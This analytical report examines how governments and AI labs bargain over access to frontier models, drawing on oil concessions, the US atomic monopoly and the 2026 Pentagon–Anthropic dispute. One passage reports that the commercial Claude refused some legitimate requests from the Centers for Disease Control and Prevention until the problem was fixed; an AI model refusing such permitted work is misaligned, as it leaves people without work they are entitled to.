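The United States is roughly in this position in late 2026. A lab that refuses its government loses the contract to a rival. The government can credibly threaten to ban one lab's model, because customers would move to another lab and the ban would do little harm to the economy. The banned lab would still suffer, since it has fixed costs and its customers might not come back.

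The labs' best defence is to refuse together. If every lab rules out the same use, the government in effect faces a single seller. But a lab that then accepted the use would win the business, so a joint refusal would be fragile. It might hold if researchers at every lab were ready to resign over the same issue.

A government has little reason to nationalize in this scenario. Owning one of five equal labs would give it nothing it couldn't get by contract, and owning all five would end the competition that keeps prices low and labs cooperative. A foreign government that signs an access agreement with only one lab is still exposed to a refusal by the home state. It would lose 80 from that refusal and almost nothing from the lab's, so it needs the home state's signature.

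### One lab clearly ahead

Suppose the leader's model is worth 100, the next-best models 60 and the free one 20, and the labs in second place compete their price down to cost. A customer that loses access to the leader's model falls back on one worth 60, so the leader can charge 20. A government department that wants the best model has the same fallback if the leader refuses it, which gives the leader a much stronger bargaining position than any lab had in the previous scenario.

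With the same two customers, banning the leader would cost the country 60, because the lab would lose 40 in sales and the home customer would lose 20. The government stands to gain only 50, so the lab can ignore the threat of a ban.

Pressure to nationalize comes from this deadlock. A takeover puts the state in charge and keeps the model running, while a shutdown destroys its value. The larger the lead, the more attractive a takeover is relative to a shutdown, provided the researchers stay. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, but warns that a single leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

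In this scenario, foreign buyers need promises of continued access from both the lab and its home state. The lab has a commercial reason to make such a promise, since customers who fear losing access will build less on its model, but its promise gives buyers little assurance if the home state can override it.

### Near-equal labs in two rival states

Suppose a second state's best model is worth 95 to the buyer. The first state can then take away only 5, even though the premium over the free model is still 80. Each state has to compete for foreign buyers by offering better terms, and a buyer would lose the full 80 only if both states refused access.

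These values depend on how much a country trusts each state's models. A neutral country might use either state's models for most work. A close ally of the United States might refuse to use Chinese models in its power grid or ministries, and so value them at 60. It would then lose 40 if Washington cut it off. The most loyal allies therefore have the least bargaining power, because nobody believes they would switch.

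Even a modest alternative can help a buyer a great deal. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that a supplier state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches complete control, so that controlling 95% of an input gives far more power than controlling 85%. Their 2025 paper gives a formula for the target's loss:

loss = β/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

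Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on inputs the dominant state can cut off. The elasticity of substitution σ (which must be above one) measures how easily the target can swap one input for another, and β measures how output grows with inputs. If AI were the only input, a fall in Ω from 99% to 90% would halve the loss, and a further fall to 80% would remove only another 15% of the original loss. The formula probably exaggerates the danger for AI. It assumes that buyers spend more on an input as it gets cheaper, but an insurer with a fixed number of claims won't process more of them because a model is free. Its spending share on free models will be tiny even if they process most of its claims.

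Clayton and colleagues say the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect partly because Russia had begun building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014. Payment systems can't be the whole explanation, since Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India.

Rivalry between states strengthens labs against their own governments. If a government bans its leading lab, customers move to the rival state's labs, so each lab can respond to a threat by warning of foreign competition. But rivalry also gives officials a security reason to want more control, and which effect is larger probably depends on how close the race looks. The rival state may also be able to withhold other inputs. For example, China dominates gallium production, which Akimitsu gives a concentration score of about 9,800 out of 10,000.

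### A leader that keeps its best model

A lab might earn 400 by selling its best model to ten companies at 40 each. If it could earn 600 by using the model to compete against them, it would keep it to itself. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses this choice for a lab that both supplies other businesses and competes with them. The lab weighs the fees it would lose against the business it would take from its customers. It could keep selling but give rivals slower service, though competition among ordinary models would erode that advantage. In Besanson's analysis, restricting the best model to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, brings longer-lasting rents. But the analysis covers a single supplier, and the rents would end once another lab reached the same level and decided to sell.

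A lab in this position can refuse everyone, including its own government. An export ban has no effect on a model the lab doesn't export, so the home state has to use other levers, such as control over chips and electricity, compulsory orders and, in the end, ownership. Pressure to nationalize should be strongest here, because officials would see a private company holding a capability that the state lacked and could not buy.

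Ordinary access agreements fail in this scenario because they promise only the best model on sale, and the lab keeps its best model for internal use. A useful agreement would have to require the lab to disclose the models it uses internally or release them within a set period.

### Leads that expire

The 80 is a value per year. If open models are about four months behind, as Mozilla estimated in September 2026, a customer that loses the best model waits about four months for a free one to match it. The loss is then about 27 if the gap stays at its full size until the last day, and about 13 if it closes steadily. A threat to interrupt supply briefly is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the annual figure.

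If exclusion is permanent, the customer stays four months behind because the frontier keeps moving, and it keeps losing up to 80 a year. But it also has years to build its own alternative.

Delay weakens the lab too. Muthoo's general principle is that the more patient side gets the better deal. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it took on the miners' union. A lab can save cash, as Anthropic has, but it can't store its lead over rivals, and a model that goes unsold during a six-month dispute may be worth very little by the end. A government that seizes a lab also has to keep funding and staffing it, or the lab's models will lose value just as fast.

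### When a promise pays better than a threat

A home state can sometimes gain by limiting its own power. In the earlier example with two competing labs and a foreign buyer that has a free model worth 20, the home state uses its veto to extract 40, leaving the buyer with 60. The buyer's government could instead fund a national model worth 70, at a cost of 10 a year. The premium would then be 30, the home state could extract only 15, and the buyer would keep 85. After paying for the model, the buyer would have 75, which is more than 60, so its government would build one.

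If the home state promises never to demand more than 20, the buyer keeps 80 without a national model and would keep 75 with one, so it goes without one. The home state gets 20 instead of 15, and both sides are better off. This is the reasoning behind Clayton and colleagues' claim that dominant powers can gain by credibly limiting their use of coercion.

But the buyer has to believe the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare frontier AI with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China did not want to depend on it, and together spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such promises are never fully credible, even between friends, and think the problem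 is worse for AI because private firms own the capability and have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

### Weak points in the reasoning

The equal split depends on Nash's assumptions that the two sides are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences completely, but a lab and a security agency clearly lack that knowledge. Economists also disagree about how outside options work. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the idea that an alternative affects a deal only if the bargainer would really leave for it, and found that this predicted behaviour well.

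On that view, the two sides start by splitting the whole 100, which gives the buyer 50. A free model worth 90 beats 50, so the lab has to leave the buyer 90 and can charge 10. A free model worth 20 doesn't beat 50, so the lab can ignore it and charge 50. The prices are 10 and 50 instead of 5 and 40, and they still rise with the premium. Nash's version may suit AI better, because a buyer can keep using the free model while it negotiates. Muthoo calls this an inside option, and it improves the buyer's terms even if the buyer never walks away.

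States also contain groups with different interests. A government that cared about voters but not about a lab's shareholders would count only the home customer's loss of 40 when it considered a shutdown, so a threat that wasn't believable at a premium of 80 would become believable. Ministries may disagree with each other, and a lab can seek support from those that rely on its model.

Foreign countries are just as divided. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) examines when a dominant state should pressure foreign firms rather than their government. Suppose Washington wants a small European country to stop using a Chinese open-weight model. Each firm that drops the model makes it less useful to the others, for instance because fewer people maintain tools for it. Firms ignore this effect on each other, and Washington can exploit that by pressing them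 one at a time. But this works only on firms that also need something American. If the country's hospitals rely on American models and its telecoms companies don't, Washington does better to threaten the government with cutting off the hospitals, and leave it to get the telecoms companies to drop the Chinese model.

The bargaining model's most serious weakness is the figure of 50 for everything the government gains by acting. If officials think an AI model could help someone attack the power grid, they may put the benefit at 500, and then no premium in these examples would stop them. Calls for state control often have little to do with rents. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*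 (2026) opposes such control and lists the usual reasons for it as safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing. Only wealth-sharing depends directly on how much the labs earn.

### What the cases should show

If the reasoning is roughly right, the cases should bear out these predictions:

- A government will hold out longer against a lab whose rivals can serve the same customers. Against a lab with no close substitute, it will soon narrow or lift a ban that hurts its own economy.
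- Restrictions on foreigners alone will last longer than restrictions that also hit users at home.
- Countries that lose access will pay for alternatives even after access returns, unless the home state would suffer some real cost by cutting them off again.
- Neutral countries with good access to both American and Chinese models will get better terms than close allies of either side.
- The obsolescing bargain will fit oil wells better than AI labs, because a well produces for decades and a model loses its lead in months.
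- A state that lets its labs publish their weights will have little leverage over foreigners who have already downloaded them, however tightly it controls the labs.
- Calls for public ownership will grow when one lab pulls ahead or withholds its best model. If they follow accidents, job losses or elections instead, the premium is not the main cause.

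## Two earlier bargains: oil concessions and atomic energy

Governments bargained with companies over oil and atomic energy for decades before language models existed. In the Middle East, foreign companies found the oil and built the wells, which the host states eventually took over. In the United States, the government owned the atomic industry from the start and shut out even Britain, which had helped to create it.

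### How an oil concession goes stale

Vernon set out the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which drew on a Harvard study of 187 large American multinationals. According to Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Vernon applied the idea to natural resources in that book.

Before anyone drills, a government has only land that may contain no oil. The company has geologists, rigs and money, and is willing to lose it all, so the government accepts a small royalty. If the company finds oil, the risk that justified its large share is gone, and it can't move its wells and pipelines. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as having turned into hostages. The government can now demand more, and the company will pay as long as it earns more by staying than by leaving.

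In 1933, Saudi Arabia granted Standard Oil of California exclusive oil rights for sixty years. The British company in neighbouring Iran had turned the area down because it believed there was no oil there. The venture, later named Aramco, first exported oil in 1939 and still had very little to show its shareholders in 1941.

The pattern is weaker outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that bargaining power shaped outcomes, but the bargain did not inherently turn against the company over time. One likely reason is that a factory continues to need new designs from its parent company, much more than an oil well does.

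### Iran, 1951

By 1951, Iran's bargain with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later renamed British Petroleum (BP), should have been out of date. The company had been there since 1909, and its refinery at Abadan could process 27 million tonnes a year. Iran's parliament refused better terms than any other oil state in the region had, and in March 1951 voted unanimously to nationalize the oil industry.

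Two months earlier, the CIA's *The Importance of Iranian and Middle East Oil to Western Europe* (1951) had estimated that small increases in production elsewhere and fuller use of other refineries could replace Iran's exports, at an extra cost to Europe of about $700 million a year. Replacing the Abadan refinery would be the hardest part and would take at least six months. If the whole Middle East were lost, the non-Soviet world would have to cut its oil consumption by about 10%, with rationing even in the United States, and the analysts saw no satisfactory long-term remedy.

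Iran therefore controlled something valuable that buyers could do without. The major oil companies refused its oil and supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead (US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, 1975). BP advertised in the world's main newspapers that it would sue anyone who bought the oil, and a British court in Aden ruled that one tanker's cargo still belonged to BP. The other companies also had their own reason to refuse the oil, since rewarding nationalization in Iran might encourage it in countries where they held concessions.

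The boycott was less painful than *Time* expected in June 1951, when it warned that nobody could replace Abadan's refining capacity for a long time. Anglo-Iranian raised output at its refineries in Europe, Australia and elsewhere in the Middle East, according to *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (Norouzi, 2025). A CIA study reproduced in the Mossadegh Project's *Iran's Status in the Cold War* found that Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had largely made up for the lost production within the year.

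An American mission reported in early 1944 that for the next ten to fifteen years the Middle East would probably be able to produce up to four times as much oil as it could sell. Any one of the four groups of companies there could have met the whole demand for the region's oil. Iran also couldn't easily find anyone else to carry its oil, because seven large companies controlled most of the tankers and foreign sales outlets.

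The boycott left the Iranian government short of money but did not bring it down. In August 1953, the army deposed Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh with covert help from the CIA. A consortium took over the oil operations the following year, with 40% for BP, 14% for Shell, 6% for a French company and 40% for American companies. Iran kept formal ownership and received half of the profits. Saudi Arabia had won the same share of profits in 1950 without any interruption to its exports.

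### Saudi Arabia buys Aramco

Saudi Arabia and Aramco signed their profit-sharing agreement on 30 December 1950, according to a State Department record. Time reported that the new terms gave King Ibn Saud $90 million for that year instead of the $60 million due under the old royalty. The old terms gave him 34 cents a barrel, so the new ones gave him about 51 cents. Much of the increase came from the US Treasury, because Aramco could subtract its Saudi income tax from its American tax bill.

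| Date | What the Saudi government held |
|---|---|
| December 1950 | Half of Aramco's profits, no shares |
| February 1971 | 55% of the profits |
| January 1973 | 25% of the company |
| 1974 | 60% of the company |
| 1980 | 100%, with financial effect backdated to 1976 |
| November 1988 | A new state company, Saudi Aramco, to take over Aramco's work |

For twenty years, the Saudi share of the profits stayed at half and the companies kept all of Aramco's shares. Both arrangements ended within the next decade. *Energy to the World* (McMurray 2024), a history that Aramco published, shows how the market had changed. By 1970, the United States was consuming 14.7 million barrels a day and producing only 9.6 million. By 1972, industry experts put the world's spare supply at about half a million barrels a day, less than a tenth of the roughly 5.7 million that Saudi Arabia alone was producing. In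 1951, by contrast, the companies had replaced most of Iran's 700,000 barrels a day within months.

Libya was the first to exploit the tighter market. In 1970, it restricted foreign producers' output, and by September the American company Occidental had agreed to pay more. The other companies followed, and Libya's posted price rose by 30 cents a barrel. Occidental's dependence on its Libyan oil was enough to end the unity the companies had maintained in 1951.

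Algeria took 51% of French oil operations in 1971, and Iraq nationalized the main Western concession there the next year. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, preferred to buy in gradually because he expected outright nationalization everywhere to make producing countries compete on price. The Saudi government paid more than $500 million for its first 25%, under a plan that would have given it 51% by 1982, according to Time's *Oil*. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 and the embargo on countries that supported Israel followed, and the price of Saudi crude rose from $3.01 a barrel to $11.65 in three months. Kuwait demanded 60% of its own oil company that December, and Saudi Arabia took 60% of Aramco in 1974, eight years ahead of that plan. The Saudi government agreed in 1979 to buy the rest and signed the deal in 1980, according to Saudi Aramco's *1980s*.

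In 1972, Saudis headed only four of Aramco's 44 departments and held 12% of its management jobs, according to McMurray. These figures suggest that the government's purchase of Aramco can't be explained simply by Saudis having learned to run an oil company. After the purchase, the government kept Aramco on to manage the business and maintained close technical ties with its former owners.

Vernon's sunk investment was present in both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. The buyers' alternatives explain more. Companies could walk away from a country's oil if other wells could replace it; otherwise, the host set the terms. Britain had also withdrawn its forces from the Gulf in 1971, and by then smaller firms such as Occidental were competing with the seven majors. Because these things changed together, the two cases can't show how much each contributed.

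Scarcity gave producers much more power over the price than over particular buyers. The journalist Anthony Sampson described in *The Seven Sisters* (1975) how oil companies defeated the embargo on the Netherlands by trebling deliveries from Nigeria and doubling those from Iran, so that the Dutch lost no more oil than other countries did. The exporters could hurt anyone badly only by cutting total production, which also hurt countries they had no quarrel with.

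The scarcity didn't last either. After the embargo ended in March 1974, the United States ordered carmakers to double average mileage within about ten years. By 1982, demand was so slack that Aramco shut down its first commercially productive well, which could still produce 1,800 barrels a day. This fits the prediction that buyers who have lost access will pay for alternatives even after they regain it.

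### Washington and its own oil companies

In 1943, Aramco's home state, the United States, tried to buy the company. Officials feared that America was running out of oil and that Britain would take over the Saudi concession. Aramco's owners had asked Washington to support the Saudi king with wartime aid, and had offered it a reserve of cheap oil in return. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes wanted the company instead. The economist Herbert Feis, who took part in the talks for the State Department, said the companies had "gone fishing for a cod and had caught a whale". Ickes asked for all the shares in August, came down to a third, and gave up in November when the owners refused even that.

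When the talks about shares began, Roosevelt had already released the aid to Saudi Arabia that the companies needed. He had done so six months earlier, in February 1943, by declaring the kingdom's defence vital to the United States. Washington could then have stopped the aid only by harming a country it had just called vital. The government would probably have done better to ask for the stake before releasing the aid.

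In 1952, the oil companies gained leverage from a foreign crisis. The Justice Department was using a grand jury to investigate whether they ran a worldwide cartel, while the State Department was asking them to sell Iran's oil. President Truman ended the criminal case in January 1953 on national security grounds and ordered a civil suit instead. A year later, the companies told the government that pursuing even the civil suit would delay the Iranian consortium, and within weeks the Attorney General issued a favourable opinion on the consortium plan.

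The Justice Department's lawyers had wanted to give Iranian oil to smaller American companies, which would have created competition. Eleven of these companies asked for a combined 36% of the consortium. They received 5%, which the majors gave up from their own share, and an Exxon executive later agreed with a senator that this was window dressing. He also said the small companies lacked the foreign outlets to sell more. If he was right, the government had no alternative to the majors, so its threat to prosecute them gave it little leverage. But the consortium's backers had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody tested it.

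### Where oil resembles AI

Buyers' alternatives limit a state's leverage in much the same way in both industries. An open-weight model that nearly matches the best one gives AI customers an alternative, as Kuwaiti oil did for Europe in 1951. If the gap between the best models and the alternatives is large, a state that can block the best models is closer to the position of the oil exporters in 1973. Occidental's retreat parallels a situation where several labs refuse the same government request until one of them complies.

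The Dutch case applies only partly to AI. A customer that a lab refuses to serve can often still reach its model through a service that forwards requests, just as Shell sent Nigerian oil to Rotterdam. But several of these services are American companies, so the office that bans a sale could also apply the ban to them.

The differences are mostly physical. An oilfield can't be moved, but a lab can copy a model's weights to another country in hours, and a government that seized only the building would not get weights the lab had already moved. Copying also makes a stolen model harder to recover than stolen oil. BP could wait for a tanker to reach a port where British law applied, but a court that found one copy of the weights would still have to find the rest.

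Oil left in the ground during a dispute is still there afterwards, and the producers of 1973 could expect to sell it later for more. A model's lead expires, which puts a lab closer to the manufacturers in the 49-country study, whose host countries still needed the next design. Data centres abroad are the part of the AI industry most like an oil well.

Aramco's position during the embargo is a warning for any company with major assets under another government. On Saudi orders, the American-run company stopped supplying the American military with products made from Saudi oil. Senators called this disloyal. Aramco's chief executive, Frank Jungers, believed that refusing would have led to immediate nationalization and ended whatever influence Washington still had there.

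### The American atomic monopoly

Atomic energy followed a different course because the state had paid to develop it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body with five members, which owned all fissile material in the country (the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and the plants that made it in quantity. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons, and allowed the death penalty in the worst cases of passing on restricted data with intent to harm the country.

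Washington established its monopoly on atomic energy before a private industry existed, whereas it has at times seized railroads, telephones and steel mills from their owners. It still needed contractors to do the work. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government employees and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

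These contractors had some bargaining power because they had other businesses to go back to. The chemical company DuPont, which had built Hanford and run it for a fee of one dollar, wanted to leave after the war. To persuade General Electric to replace it, the government agreed to pay for a new atomic laboratory near the company's base in upstate New York. A contractor could ask for better terms or leave, but it could not take the plant or sell the product to anyone else.

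### How Britain lost access

Britain was once ahead of the United States in atomic research. In 1941, its scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, and their report helped persuade the United States to start a full programme. That autumn, Roosevelt proposed coordinating the two countries' work, but Britain was slow to accept. By January 1943, the Americans were so far ahead that they restricted what they told the British. Britain had lost most of its leverage in little more than a year because it delayed cooperation while the American programme advanced.

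Churchill regained American cooperation through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which each country also promised not to use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, he and Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless they jointly ended it.

The promise lasted less than two years. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement. Congress wrote the 1946 Act without knowing of either commitment. Its secrecy rules ended the sharing of weapons information, and it forbade exchanges on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. News that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union hardened opinion while Congress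 was considering the bill. Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

The president's secret promise could not bind Congress, which had never heard of it. Any government that now relies on an informal assurance of access to American AI models faces a similar risk.

### Britain's own bomb

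A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had insisted a few months earlier that Britain must have one "with the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, argued in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that ministers decided almost instinctively, assuming that a great power had to have the most important new weapon, and not in response to any immediate threat. If so, regaining American help was at most part of the reason for building the bomb, though it soon became a central aim.

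Britain did have one thing that Washington badly needed, a right to a share of the uranium ore that the two countries jointly bought from the Belgian Congo under wartime arrangements. In January 1948, it let the United States take all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before America used the bomb. In return, it got information on a limited list of subjects, and less than British officials had hoped for. Britain was in a weak position because it needed American economic aid, and some senators wanted the consultation right gone before they voted for that aid.

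On 3 October 1952, after almost six years of work, Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the coast of Western Australia, with a force of about 25,000 tonnes of TNT. Four weeks later, the United States tested a thermonuclear device about four hundred times as powerful, which put Britain behind the frontier again.

Churchill's government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. The first tests, in May and June 1957, fell well short of the designers' target yield of a million tonnes of TNT. A test on 8 November yielded about 1.8 million tonnes. On 2 July 1958, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the next day Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. It allowed them to exchange weapon designs and provided for the sale of an American submarine reactor to Britain.

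### Did the bomb win back access?

The amended law is good evidence that it did. It let the United States share weapon design information only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons of its own. The congressional committee explained that the ally needed the ability, laboratories and plants to make a variety of weapons, and that testing a few bombs was not enough. Britain was the only ally that qualified.

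Britain's weapons programme also gave it knowledge to trade, which a country without a programme would have lacked. When British and American weapons scientists met in August and September 1958, the Americans took an interest in British designs and in one test, which they encouraged Britain to go ahead with. Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, noted with pleasure in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving.

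The dates complicate this account, because Eisenhower promised Macmillan in October 1957 that he would ask Congress to change the law, two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in the London Review of Books in 1992 that Britain's tests before the promise were a bluff, and that the most powerful device tested was mainly a large fission bomb. Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001), which drew on official records, gives the programme more credit and shows that the later devices were genuine. In both versions, Eisenhower made his promise before Britain had a proven megaton weapon.

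The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, three weeks before the two leaders met, and Washington suddenly wanted help from its allies' scientists. Keeping atomic secrets from Britain also protected much less than it had in 1946, since the Soviet Union already had atomic and hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower, who had commanded British troops in the war, thought the 1946 Act had treated Britain badly. Britain provided bases for American bombers and had agreed in March 1957 to take American missiles, so hosting American forces gave it leverage that did not depend on its own bomb.

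France, the best available test case, tested an atomic bomb in February 1960 but received no comparable agreement on weapon design. The comparison is imperfect because French politics were different and American officials doubted France's security, but it suggests that building a capability was not sufficient by itself. Britain did need to build one, because Congress made that a legal requirement, though Soviet progress and Britain's usefulness as an ally seem to have determined when the law changed.

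Renewed access brought a new kind of dependence. Britain adapted an American warhead instead of relying on its own designs, and in 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile in favour of Skybolt, a missile the United States was developing. Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962, and Macmillan secured Polaris submarine missiles in its place after a tense meeting with President Kennedy. This only partly supports the idea that countries keep paying for alternatives after a cut-off, because Britain kept its laboratories and plants but gave up the most expensive alternative.

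### One customer and millions

Some of this applies to AI. Researchers carry much of a leading lab's knowledge in their heads, as British scientists did when they went home from Los Alamos in 1946. One of them, William Penney, led the British bomb project. A country that catches up may also find, as Britain did in 1952, that the leader is about to move ahead again. And if Congress required foreign governments to show AI ability of their own before they could use the strongest American models, a modest national programme might be worth more for the access it secured than for what its models could do.

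The comparison with atomic energy fails most clearly because the markets differ. The US government paid for the whole atomic industry and was its only important customer, so closing it off in 1946 deprived no company of income and no hospital or bank of a tool it used. Closing off a lab like Anthropic, which sells mainly to other businesses, would deprive the lab of income and its customers of tools they use.

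The US government loosened its monopoly on atomic energy as civilian customers appeared. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence in 1954, when selling electricity from them began to look possible, and let them own the fuel ten years later. A government that took sole ownership of frontier AI labs today would be doing so when the labs already had civilian customers.

Enforcement was also easier in the atomic case. Making fissile material required uranium ore, enormous plants and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could weigh what came out. Training a frontier model also takes large sites that a government can find, but the finished weights fit on a few hard drives, and nobody can count the copies. Between 1946 and 1952, Britain also had no equivalent of the slightly older open-weight models that a country can download today, so the cut-off left it without a bomb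 until it built its own.

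## The Pentagon against Anthropic: a large customer and a supplier that refused

When DuPont wanted to leave Hanford after World War II, the government kept the plutonium plant and found another contractor to run it. In 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had a dispute with Anthropic, a contractor that owned its product, the Claude models. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military for almost any purpose but refused to allow two uses. Pentagon officials would accept no limits except those in the law.

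### How the talks broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits over the dispute, set out its history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. Its usage policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

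In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, and officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

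Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of its systems, and would cut it off from every federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

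Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides never signed it.

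### The threat to compel

According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the act, which is much stronger than the part the Biden administration had used to collect safety-test results.

Title I lets the president issue priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. If Anthropic had too little computing power for all its customers, it would have to serve the Pentagon first. The government routinely uses such orders, including for software, and their legality was not in dispute. But they would not have helped Hegseth much, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms.

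The Act also lets the president make a capable company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defence requires. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used allocation since, so courts have said little about its limits.

Rozenshtein argues that whether the Act lets the government demand Claude without the limits depends on whether that would be the same product. The government could argue that it would be, since the weights would be identical and only the contract would change. The power to set conditions on allocation would then seem to cover the demand. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so the government would be ordering a new product. The Act does not clearly authorise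 that, and under its regulations a company can normally turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but that neither side is certain to win.

Using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government relied on an old procedural law that gave it less authority than the Defense Production Act would, but judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product. If a lab's training choices count as speech, forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

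Retraining matters because a new contract doesn't change how a model behaves. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military version had fewer such restrictions, but an order that changed only the contract could still leave the Pentagon with a model that refused some of its tasks.

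Before the deadline, Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give in. Anthropic didn't give in, and Hegseth never invoked the Act. He had threatened both to compel Anthropic, which made sense only if the Pentagon could not replace Claude, and to ban it, which made sense only if it could. By choosing the ban, Hegseth showed some confidence in the other vendors, though doubts about the Act may also have influenced him.

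### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon issued its designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the newer law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the older one start in an ordinary trial court.

| | Older law | Newer law |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
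| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions or otherwise subverting a system | Also "manipulating" a product's design or operation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result in 2026 | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | Three judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |

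On 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, Lin had already suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the older law. Her August ruling made the suspension permanent. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The designation also did not meet the law's own requirements, because openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage.

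She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he mentioned none in his letters. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth to order military contractors to boycott Anthropic.

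Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She wrote that it was free to choose another vendor.

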